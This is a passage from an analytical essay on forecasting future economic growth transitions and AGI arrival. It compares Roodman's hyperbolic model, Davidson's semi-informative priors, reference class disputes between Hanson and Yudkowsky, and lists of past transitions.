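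Garfinkel fitted the equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one data point at a time, and B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, B was above zero most of the time, but mainly because of a single figure, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, a period that roughly covers the arrival of farming. The result disappeared without that figure.

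Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence independent of McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal and bones, from each period as a rough measure of population. In many regions the counts rise steeply for a time, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun there, and then level off or fall. This looks more like separate episodes of growth than steady acceleration. He estimates about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for this question.

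His other reasons come from economic history. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with something like thirty times as many people, had little technological progress at the time. If larger populations produce more invention, it should have begun in China. Economies before industry also depended almost entirely on plants for energy, as food, fodder or firewood, which may have limited growth until coal came into use. He reports that most prominent economic historians describe a change in how growth worked. Kremer's model can partly explain why Britain came first, since ideas cross borders and the relevant population is everyone in contact with one another. But that makes the model a poor guide to where a breakthrough happens, and perhaps to when.

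Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. An explosion requires only that B exceed zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so evidence against a B of 1 does not count against his model. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and proposed treating the data from 5000 BCE to 1700 as consistent with continuous acceleration if the estimate of B is not significantly below 0.5.

The interval from −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value, but it contains zero and only just reaches values near Roodman's. Even if every figure is accurate, the estimates from before 1700 do not distinguish exponential growth from the acceleration that Roodman found.

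When the data cannot settle which model is right, the choice depends on how plausible each model was beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, argues that this favours continuous acceleration. Three separate exponentials need about twice as many parameters as Roodman's model, which has four. Extra parameters always improve the fit, but each has to take a particular value, so any given set of three exponentials was less probable beforehand. Christiano also fitted spliced curves to random processes he knew were continuous, and the curves often looked convincing there too. He suspects that people take the three exponentials seriously only because of a folk belief in great revolutions, which rests on the same kind of guesswork as the population figures.

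He adds that growth after 1500, the best-documented period, rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answers that a transition spread over a few hundred years would look the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population independently of any long-run law. He also doubts that simplicity deserves so much weight. Foragers, farmers and factory workers lived so differently that he would be surprised if one variable and a few fixed parameters described them all.

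The disagreement over whether growth accelerates continuously or in jumps is narrower than it looks. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. Garfinkel considers the two accounts about equally plausible on present evidence, and Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. Garfinkel also thinks that even if growth moves in jumps, two past jumps should make another more likely than not. Christiano's rule of thumb is that acceleration comes at random, on a timescale set by the current doubling time. This is close to Erdil's constant chance per doubling. The evidence against a purely continuous law comes more from the nineteenth century, when growth exceeded even Roodman's fitted curve, than from antiquity.

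### The broken link between output and population

All these models depend on extra output producing something that creates further ideas, which in Kremer's model is people. Davidson argues that the link between output and population broke around 1880, when birth rates in the richest countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. Since then, more output has made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous.

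Roodman's plain-language article uses a numerical example to show why this matters. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next generation each input rises from 6 to 42 and output rises 49-fold. This example corresponds to a B of 0.5, very close to Roodman's estimate from history.

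If population stops responding to output, one of the inputs no longer joins in. Davidson finds that capital and technology alone do not reinforce each other strongly enough to keep growth accelerating, for realistic values of how fast ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones worked out what happens instead. Suppose that technology grows at a rate g · p / A^(1−φ), where a φ below 1 means that progress becomes harder as technology advances. Growth can then be steady only if population grows steadily too, and its rate is

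technology growth = n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of population or, more exactly, of the number of researchers. If n falls towards zero, so does technological progress. Davidson gives about 75% probability to explanations of this kind for the steady growth of the past century. With population growth slowing, they predict slower growth in this century, not an explosion.

The accelerating models assume that higher output leads to a larger population, which is no longer true. Once that assumption failed, the models should have predicted the slow growth since 1960. The old curve therefore cannot simply be extended, because the historical law gives the year 2047 only if higher output still increases population. The curve also cannot be used to determine whether AI systems could take the place of the missing people and restore the feedback, since that depends on present conditions.

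Worldwide growth, however, kept rising long after 1880, because poorer countries went through the change later. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked only in 1968, at 2.1% a year. Demographers lost confidence in von Foerster's curve at about that time, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing gap between the curve and the data to the late 1970s. The break in world product therefore falls somewhere between 1880 and 1970.

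Roodman also points out that steady growth is harder to explain than it seems. Standard growth models produce it because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. Yet population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept rising at a fairly even pace. A growing share of people working in research can offset slower population growth for a time, but that share cannot rise for ever. He concludes that the past two centuries of steady growth may be a temporary phase, and Davidson agrees.

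### More data, but one law

Treating acceleration as continuous provides a much larger sample. Roodman has 36 observations, while the methods based on transitions have two or three, and he estimates the most important parameter with a standard error of 0.05. He also models the errors, so a reader can see where the model fails, which is not possible with Hanson's curves.

The 36 observations provide less information than 36 independent ones would, because the early population estimates are partly based on one another. More importantly, they form a single sample only if the same law, with the same s and B, held for 12,000 years. This assumption allows growth in the Bronze Age to count as evidence about growth in the 2040s, just as exchangeability allows separate past transitions to count as evidence about the next one.

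*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a direct reason to doubt that growth accelerates continuously. Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with an equation in which the growth rate is a constant plus a term proportional to population. No single set of parameters fitted the whole period. One set works until about 1693 and another from then until 2000, with growth at a given population about four times as fast in the later period. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The second curve also fails after 2000, and he expects population to peak around 2030.

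His fits include no error model and use the same doubtful early figures as everyone else's, so his date of 1693 for the break is only approximate. But Roodman's model also goes wrong around then, and the break moves the forecast by eleven centuries. The curve fitted to the first eleven thousand years reaches infinity in 3130, and the one fitted to the next three centuries reaches it in 2030.

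## Choosing a reference class

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's curve are useful for forecasting the next economic transition only if it resembles the past cases behind them. A reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster treats as similar. Psychologists and planners have studied how to choose one since the 1970s, mostly for problems with dozens or hundreds of past cases. Someone forecasting an economic transition has only two or three, and must also decide whether to compare it to the arrival of farming and industry or to inventions, research programmes or failed prophecies.

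### Where the method works

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about a particular case from information about the class it belongs to. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel can look at its author, style and plot, or at how novels of that type usually sell. People rely mainly on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable, which Kahneman and Tversky considered perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They recommended starting from the class average and moving towards one's own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. If an editor's opinion of manuscripts had no relation to their sales, the best forecast for every book would be the class average.

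*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that shows how large the difference can be. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert saw no reason to think this team was better than the others, and it took eight years to finish.

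Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this into a procedure. A planner finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. On average, rail projects had cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. A planner with an estimate of $1 billion for a new railway would start from about $1.45 billion. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

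The procedure works because the planner does not have to imagine what might go wrong. Flyvbjerg blames most overruns on optimism and on deliberate understatement by people competing for funds, and using a record of actual costs avoids both. He requires a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. He also concedes that the method may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and an economy that doubles every few weeks would be one.

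Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious about distant forecasts. They called some problems, such as predicting when someone would find a cure for leukaemia, essentially unique because there is almost no record of similar cases. They wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes.

They did suggest making unlike cases comparable by changing the quantity being forecast. A bridge and a computer system have very different costs but may exceed their budgets by similar percentages. Hanson similarly compares speed-ups instead of growth rates. This helps only if the new quantity reflects a cause that the cases share. Overruns on both kinds of project come from overly optimistic planning, but nobody has identified a common cause for the speed-ups that came with farming and industry.

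### One case, many classes

A railway tunnel belongs to two of Flyvbjerg's classes, so its planner could expect an overrun of 45% if it counts as a railway or 34% if it counts as a tunnel. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach took up in the twentieth century. Any case belongs to many classes, their rates differ, and nothing in the rates shows which class to use. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every major account of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency.

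The choice makes little practical difference for the tunnel, but it matters much more in a puzzle that Roth and Tolbert (2025) retell in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them pay. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% by the Scouts and 33% by the Canadians.

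Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, which means he paid. So knowing how classes overlap can tell us more than the rate for any one class. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that rates for two overlapping classes often support an informative conclusion about a case that belongs to both. But forecasters need accurate rates to start from, and they have none for any class that contains the next economic transition.

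Roth and Tolbert find that the problem becomes easier when a forecaster makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit a hospital's past records equally well but give different predictions about which patients will be readmitted. The hospital can group the patients for whom the predictions differ and count how many return. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and its owner can correct it. Repeating this can remove most of the disagreement. The method can't help with a single prediction, such as a forecast of the next economic transition.

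### Laplace's rule and its flaw

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the most developed attempt to use reference classes for a question of this kind. Davidson forecast when researchers would build AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Forecasting AGI is similar to forecasting the next economic transition because neither event has ever happened, though the two are not the same.

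Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession. Each year of research is a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k / (n + k + 1)

AI research is usually said to have begun at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 yearly failures. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 was therefore 16/81, or about 20%.

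Applying the rule in 1956 shows the problem with this figure. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although very few ambitious research projects succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With one-month trials, the chance within ten years rises to 99%, and with two-year trials it falls to 83%.

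Davidson therefore replaces the rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. In Laplace's rule it is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. If it is 1/100 with one virtual success, a hundred failures reduce the chance for the next trial to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, they reduce it only to 1/110.
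- The start date determines how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given increase in research or computing power.

With one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the next k trials is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4%, by 2036.

Davidson found that the first-trial probability mattered most. When it is 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

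### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose a first-trial probability. The next table shows the value or limit he drew from each and what it implies for 2036, assuming yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| Basis | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 20% |
| Goals of established research fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% |
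| Technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Past transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Goals of established research fields, conservative | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Goals of established research fields, lower limit | above 1/3000 | above 0.5% |

Davidson thought the most informative class was research fields with an ambitious goal. He listed 11 such goals that scientists and engineers had reached, in a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he adjusted for this in his conservative estimate, a 25% chance of success within a century.

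We can check the method by applying it to the technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If it gave each a high chance of success, it would predict several world-changing inventions per decade, far more than we would expect from history.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data, which come from a study of how long mathematicians took to settle well-known problems. Davidson still thought they were the least informative class, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

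The class of past transformative technologies is closest to the record of economic transitions. Davidson assumes that two developments so far have transformed work and society, the same number as the transitions in the growth record. He also assumes that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI would be only one of the possible transformative developments, so its own chance must be lower, which gives an upper limit of 1/130.

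The limit depends almost entirely on how one counts time. In calendar years, two events in the 12,000 years since farming began average one every 6,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/6,000 implies a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 7.7% for 1/130. Counting by technological progress gives recent years far more weight, because so much more was invented in them. Davidson therefore has to choose how to measure time, as Erdil does.

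If 1/130 is instead a fixed yearly chance of any transformative development, the chance of one within a century is 54%. Erdil's calculation with doublings of world product gives 30%. The two figures are fairly close, but they are not independent, because both calculations count two events and weight modern years much more heavily than earlier ones. Davidson admits that the class of transformative developments may contain none with an impact comparable to AGI's.

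He used all four classes to choose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

### The forecast and its age

Davidson then changed the definition of a trial. If each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as one trial, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest systems counts as one, the estimate becomes 15%. He expected both quantities to grow fast, so many trials would fit into a few years.

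He gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and reserved the last 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His final estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Less favourable inputs lowered these figures to 1% and 5%, and more favourable ones raised them to 18% and 35%. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, puts the chance by 2050 at about 11% and notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects these results.

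Davidson also tested models in which AGI requires several achievements in sequence, because real research proceeds in steps, while his trials are all alike. In these models, the chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The sequential models assume no knowledge of how many steps remain, so the next one could be the last.

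These forecasts date from 2021 and are based only on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the calculation with yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, down from 4.2%. Almost all of the drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen.

AI systems have meanwhile become far more capable, but the method doesn't reflect this because a trial can only succeed or fail. Davidson listed this as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, since AI systems were then nowhere near AGI, but it could now make them too low. His figures for computing power also rely on a forecast that spending would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay constant. If spending rose faster, the trials would happen sooner, so more would already have failed and more would fit into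 the next few years.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The choice of class had already caused a dispute about Hanson's forecast. In his blog post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he used "singularity" to mean a possible future jump to a faster growth mode. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about the subject imagined in detail how it might happen and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. He proposed using past growth modes as the reference class instead, which again gave him a doubling time of weeks. He expected people to make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, and advised readers to keep "a wary open mind".

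On the discussion site Less Wrong, a user called taw put the singularity in another class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. Taw said such beliefs had come true 0% of the time and concluded that readers should dismiss the singularity too.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered both of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He calls such disputes "reference class tennis" because each side can always respond with a different class. As an example, he offers his own class of fundamental changes in how designs come about, whose two past members are the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. He draws the lesson from these that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative.

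Each reference class would also seem right in hindsight if its prediction came true. If one AI system improved itself very rapidly, people would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare that to the start of farming, and if nothing happened, they would think of failed prophecies. In the comments, Yudkowsky adds that people tend to search for a class that supports what they already believe. Calling the result an outside view then hides the reasoning behind the choice.

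Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view can work. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished earlier essays. Past essays predict the next one because the same student writes all of them under similar conditions. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. He accepts such a forecast if there are many past cases and the new one is no more different from them than they are from each other. But he does not think the method's success with essays is a reason to stop at Hanson's estimate and ignore other arguments.

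Hanson replied that he had never meant to stop the discussion and had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than that one post suggested. He thought inside and outside views differ only by degree. An outside view relies on easily observed features that have proved useful before, while an inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about hidden ones. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how reliable concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been in earlier forecasts. Yudkowsky wanted to list the events without labels and see how much could be inferred from them about the future. He thought farming, described this way, would seem to reveal very little about AI.

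The next transition could be very different from both farming and industry and still meet Yudkowsky's condition about similarity, because those two are very different from each other. The growth record clearly fails the other condition, that there be many cases. Two transitions give a forecaster some reason to take another large speed-up seriously, but they don't justify ignoring further evidence.

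The class of failed prophecies has plenty of cases, but it measures how often people who predicted a new world were right, not how often the world changed. Hardly anyone foresaw farming or industry, so neither counts as a success in this class. A low success rate is a good reason to distrust someone who offers only conviction, but it is not an estimate of how often transitions occur. A record without successes does not imply a probability of zero, either. After a hundred failures, Laplace's rule still gives the next prediction a 1 in 102 chance of being right.

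### How far the rates can differ

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used many reference classes to collect base rates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. The rates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he interpreted it. The table shows four of his classes and his overall averages, which also cover current AI systems.

| Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
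|---|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| All classes, weighted | – | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The figures vary almost as much within some classes as between them. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, but the rate this implies depends on which species count as newly capable. It is 50% if only humans count. It falls to about 6% if all eight species of great ape count, because only one of them caused extinctions, and to 0.1% if all 450 or so species of primates count.

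Freitas-Groff also uses major inventions as a reference class, which is closer to the question of economic transitions. He estimates the chance that a major invention will transform society at between about 1% and 18%, depending on which inventions count as major and which changes count as transformative.

He defends the exercise against the charge of reference class tennis. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, anyone who gives great weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI. He calls the work rough, and some of the numbers can't be right. For deaths caused by current AI systems, the geometric mean is higher than the largest estimate among its inputs. The overall averages are therefore much less informative than the spread between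 classes.

### Averaging and weighting

Forecasters who can't agree on one class might average several, but they would still have to agree on which kind of average to use. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean is more than a hundred times his geometric mean. Suppose one class gives a probability of 10% and another gives 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.3%. Adding a third class that gives 0.0001% lowers the arithmetic mean to 3.3% and the geometric mean to 0.02%. Adding classes can change either average, and no rule determines which ones to include.

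The arithmetic mean has a clear justification when exactly one class gives the right probability and each class's weight is the chance that it is the right one. Davidson combines his definitions of a trial this way, and adjusts the weights according to how well each definition predicted the failures so far.

The same kind of adjustment quickly rules out bad assumptions. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row was 1/65, or 1.5%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it was 82%. If both assumptions had equal weight in 1956, Laplace's rule would have less than 2% of the weight by 2020. But the same failures hardly help to choose between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, because they had a 61% chance under the first and a 94% chance under the second. The choice still affects the forecast, since 1/100 gives a 9% chance of AGI by 2036 and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

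Weighting the classes by similarity requires deciding which features count, which the data can show if there are enough cases. *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017), an essay on Less Wrong, compares the outside view to a regression, in which past projects show how much the budget or the number of people affects completion time. Two transitions are too few to show which features matter, because a straight line fits two points perfectly whether the chosen feature is population, literacy or trade.

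The weights then come from judgement, and the forecast depends largely on them. People who agree on every historical fact can reach different forecasts because they disagree about what the next transition is like. Someone who trusts the growth record completely could take Erdil's 30% chance of a transition within a century. Someone who gives half the weight to failed prophecies, with a chance close to zero, would get about 15%, and someone who gives them 90% of the weight would get about 3%.

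### Modelling the causes

The remaining remedy is to explain why the past cases turned out as they did. The Less Wrong essay uses the example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a government rewards the managers of shoe factories for the number of shoes they make, they will find ways to raise the number without making more shoes that people can use. A central bank that tries to steer national output is in a different position, because output depends on thousands of firms and no single manager gains anything by distorting it. Someone who knows how the law works can see this without arguing about which class the bank belongs to, while someone judging only by past cases like the shoe factories would expect the bank to fail in the same way.

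The essay criticises Hanson's forecast on the same grounds. It argues that each transition already has a reasonable explanation in its own time and place, and that probably no single explanation connects brains, farming, industry and future technology. In the comments, its author proposed testing this by asking whether the discovery of a large new archive about the Industrial Revolution would change what we believe about the start of farming or about future technology.

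The hierarchical model pools the transitions, so it implies that a sufficiently large archive would change someone's view. Anyone who thinks it would not should not pool them. One commenter said such an archive might well change their view, citing Hanson's suggestion that each of the last three transitions came from a change in how innovations spread, perhaps because denser populations could divide their labour better.

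If that suggestion were right, forecasters could look for the same cause today instead of counting doublings, and could more easily decide which other events belong in the class. For now, the suggestion is only a hint. Economic historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, even though it left far better records than the beginnings of farming did.

Causal models bring back the errors that reference classes were meant to avoid. Flyvbjerg calls a focus on inside details "the road to inaccuracy", but his evidence comes from people who forecast the cost of their own projects and had reasons to be hopeful or to mislead. An economist who forecasts world growth has less of a personal stake in the answer, so the outside view may help less there than it does for railways. It probably helps more when people forecast the success of a technology they are building themselves.

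## How the answer depends on which events are counted

A forecaster who accepts economic history as the right class of cases still has to decide which of its events count as transitions. Hanson counts between two and four, depending on the version of his model. Other authors were looking for something else, so their lists barely overlap with his.

### What each list measures

Hanson looks for lasting changes in the growth rate of world product. He acknowledges that modelling history with a few exponentials means claiming that only a handful of the economy's thousands of large changes were fundamental. On this view, the others either mattered little or would have happened anyway, at about the same time and scale. His fits therefore have no separate growth mode for cities, writing or printing.

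Even a list of two transitions, farming and industry, can be disputed. In the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, one reader accepted farming as a clear break but saw industry as the latest part of an acceleration that began around 10,000 BCE. Erdil replied that the industrial transition began in the early seventeenth century. After seeing estimates of British output that showed no clear break then, he wrote that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

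Erdil thinks the list could also go further back. The origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of general intelligence all look abrupt to him, but he left them out because we know so little about what happened and when. He also warns that successive transitions can differ in kind. As aluminium vapour cools, it condenses and then freezes, which are similar changes, but close to absolute zero it becomes a superconductor, which is a change in a different property.

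The biologist Eörs Szathmáry counts seven major transitions in evolution, from the first cells to human language. He looks for changes in how living things store and pass on information, and for separate units merging into a larger one. His list includes neither farming nor industry, and it has no growth rates that could be used to calculate a speed-up.

According to Roodman, François Meyer was perhaps the first to propose, in 1947, a law of acceleration covering both nature and history. Meyer marked four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The first and last are close to Hanson's dates for farming and industry, but the middle two match none of Hanson's modes.

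In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon looks for breaks in total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He argues that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, until a break increases the amount. He finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and connects them with general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that spread through most of the economy.

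Despite this connection, a list of such technologies might give different dates. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a blog post about Philippon's paper, asks why computers have not produced a break. They may never produce one, or it may come late, since the break that Philippon attributes to electricity came decades after the main inventions.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the broadest criterion in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted events that the people compiling them considered important, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet.

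### Rerunning the forecast

The formula for a constant but unknown transition rate depends only on the number of completed waits and the total number of doublings on record. The next table gives its results for several lists of events, along with the t interval each list implies for the size of the next speed-up.

| List | Completed waits (doublings) | Current wait | Transition within 5 doublings | Median further wait | Central speed-up | 95% range |
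|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging and farming | 8.9, 7.5 | 10 | 29% | 11 doublings | 187-fold | 0.9-fold to 39,000-fold |
| The same, plus brain growth | 16, 8.9, 7.5 | 10 | 28% | 11 | 177-fold | 48-fold to 650-fold |
| Four-term fit | 8.7, 7.5, 3.2 | 7.3 | 40% | 7 | 25-fold | 2,200-fold slowdown to 1.3-million-fold |
| Farming mode only | 7.5 | 10 | 22% | 17.5 | 147-fold | undefined |
| Farming as the only transition | 8.9 | 17.5 | 16% | 26 | 239-fold | undefined |

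The four-term row leaves out brain growth and adds one doubling since 2000 to Hanson's figure for industry. The fourth row is for a forecaster who thinks the foraging data are too poor to use. The last row is for someone who agrees with Erdil's reader that industry was not a separate break.

The chance of a transition within five doublings, or about 95 years at the present pace, varies by a factor of two and a half across the lists of events. The top of the range for the speed-up varies by a factor of two thousand among the three lists that have a range. The central forecasts also differ widely. A 25-fold speed-up from the four-term fit's doubling time of 15 years means the economy would double every seven months, while a 187-fold speed-up from the other fit's 6.3 years means it would double every 12 days.

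Timing changes less because the formula depends mainly on the number of transitions per doubling. Including brain growth adds a transition but also a wait of 16 doublings, so the rate falls only from 7.6% to 7.1% per doubling. The four-term fit has a larger effect because it splits the industrial era in two, which adds a transition but no doublings.

The size forecast changes more because the t interval depends on how far apart the listed speed-ups are, and the economic speed-ups in the four-term fit range from 1.9 to 8.1 on the base-2 scale.

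### More transitions, smaller ones

The timing forecast is stable only if the list of past transitions is short. A forecaster who divides the same history into many more transitions will expect the next one to come much sooner but to be smaller.

In Hanson's CES fit, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 6.3, which is 15.1 halvings. If the record contains k transitions, their average size is 15.1/k halvings, wherever the dates fall. The total number of doublings is 26.4 whatever the value of k, so the waiting-time formula gives the following results.

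| Transitions counted since foraging | Average speed-up | Another within 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 187-fold | 29% |
| 3 | 33-fold | 41% |
| 5 | 8-fold | 58% |
| 10 | 3-fold | 82% |

The rate of transitions multiplied by their average size is the same in every row, 15.1/26.4 or about 0.57. This means that the growth rate has doubled an average of 0.57 times for each doubling of world product. Using the observed doubling time of 19 years for industry lowers this to 0.51. Roodman's estimate of B, which measures the same relationship in his continuous model, is 0.55. As a forecaster divides history into more and smaller steps, the list approaches Roodman's curve.

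People who disagree about the number of past transitions may still agree about how much growth has accelerated overall. Their disagreement matters most when estimating the chance of a particular outcome, such as the economy doubling within a month. If there were many small transitions, some acceleration this century is likely, but growth that fast would require several of them in quick succession.

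Philippon's breaks are a real example of a list with more frequent, smaller changes. According to The Roots of Progress, he suggests a roughly 0.5% to 1% chance of a break each year. The chance of at least one break in a century is then 1 − 0.995^100 = 39% at the low end and 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% at the high end. His dates give completed waits of 180 and 100 years and a current wait of 96 years so far. With these waits, the waiting-time formula gives a similar chance of another break within a century, 38%.

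These breaks are far smaller than the arrival of farming or industry. On a scale where productivity in the leading economy was 1 in 1930, Philippon estimates that it rose by 0.00105 a year after 1650, 0.0046 after 1830 and 0.0418 after 1930. The yearly gain grew about fourfold at the 1830 break and ninefold at the 1930 break.

Part of the ninefold jump comes from how he built the series. He uses British data before 1930 and American data afterwards, so the change of country coincides with the break. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses American data throughout. It estimates that the yearly gain rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950 (with productivity in 1890 set to 1), only a 3.5-fold increase.

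The percentage growth rate also falls after each break, because a constant gain becomes a smaller share of a growing total. By Philippon's figures, productivity was growing by 0.21% a year just before the 1830 break and by 0.46% just before the 1930 break. After the 1930 break, growth jumped to 4.2%, then fell to about 0.9% by 2020. The growth rate at the end of each period was therefore only about double the rate at the end of the previous one. If the growth rate of world product doubled permanently, its doubling time would fall from 19 years to nine or ten, whereas a 187-fold speed-up would cut it to about five weeks.

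A forecaster cannot combine the frequency of Philippon's breaks with the size of Hanson's transitions, because they come from different lists of events. It would be a mistake, for example, to say that growth changes fundamentally every century or two and that each change multiplies the growth rate a hundredfold.

The Roots of Progress makes two objections to Philippon's assumption that the chance of a break is the same every year. If growth has accelerated over the very long run, breaks should have become larger and more frequent, which a constant chance does not allow for. Philippon also does not model how large each break will be. All waiting-time models, including Erdil's, have this gap, so a forecaster needs a separate estimate of size.

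### Lists with shrinking gaps

The gaps between Meyer's upswings are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 0.41 times as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next gap would last about 264 years and the next upswing would have come around 2013. The two after that would come in about 2121 and 2164, and infinitely many would occur before 2200.

World product grew no faster after 2013 than before. A defender of the list could still say the upswing was in something other than output, since Meyer's dates of 550 BCE and 1100 do not mark large changes in output either. The forecast is hard to refute because nobody has specified what counts as an upswing.

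The result also depends on assuming that the gaps keep shrinking. If we instead apply the constant-rate formula to Meyer's dates in calendar years, the chance of another upswing within the next century is 4.5%. So the same four dates can imply that the next upswing is overdue or that it is unlikely for centuries. Extrapolating Philippon's dates in Meyer's way, from gaps of 180 and 100 years, would put the next break around 1986, but Jones and colleagues find that the yearly gain in American productivity has stayed near its 1950 level.

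Kurzweil's milestones are the best-known list of this type. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to one version of it, with 28 events. He measured the rate of change at each event as one divided by the number of years until the next, and found that it closely follows

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

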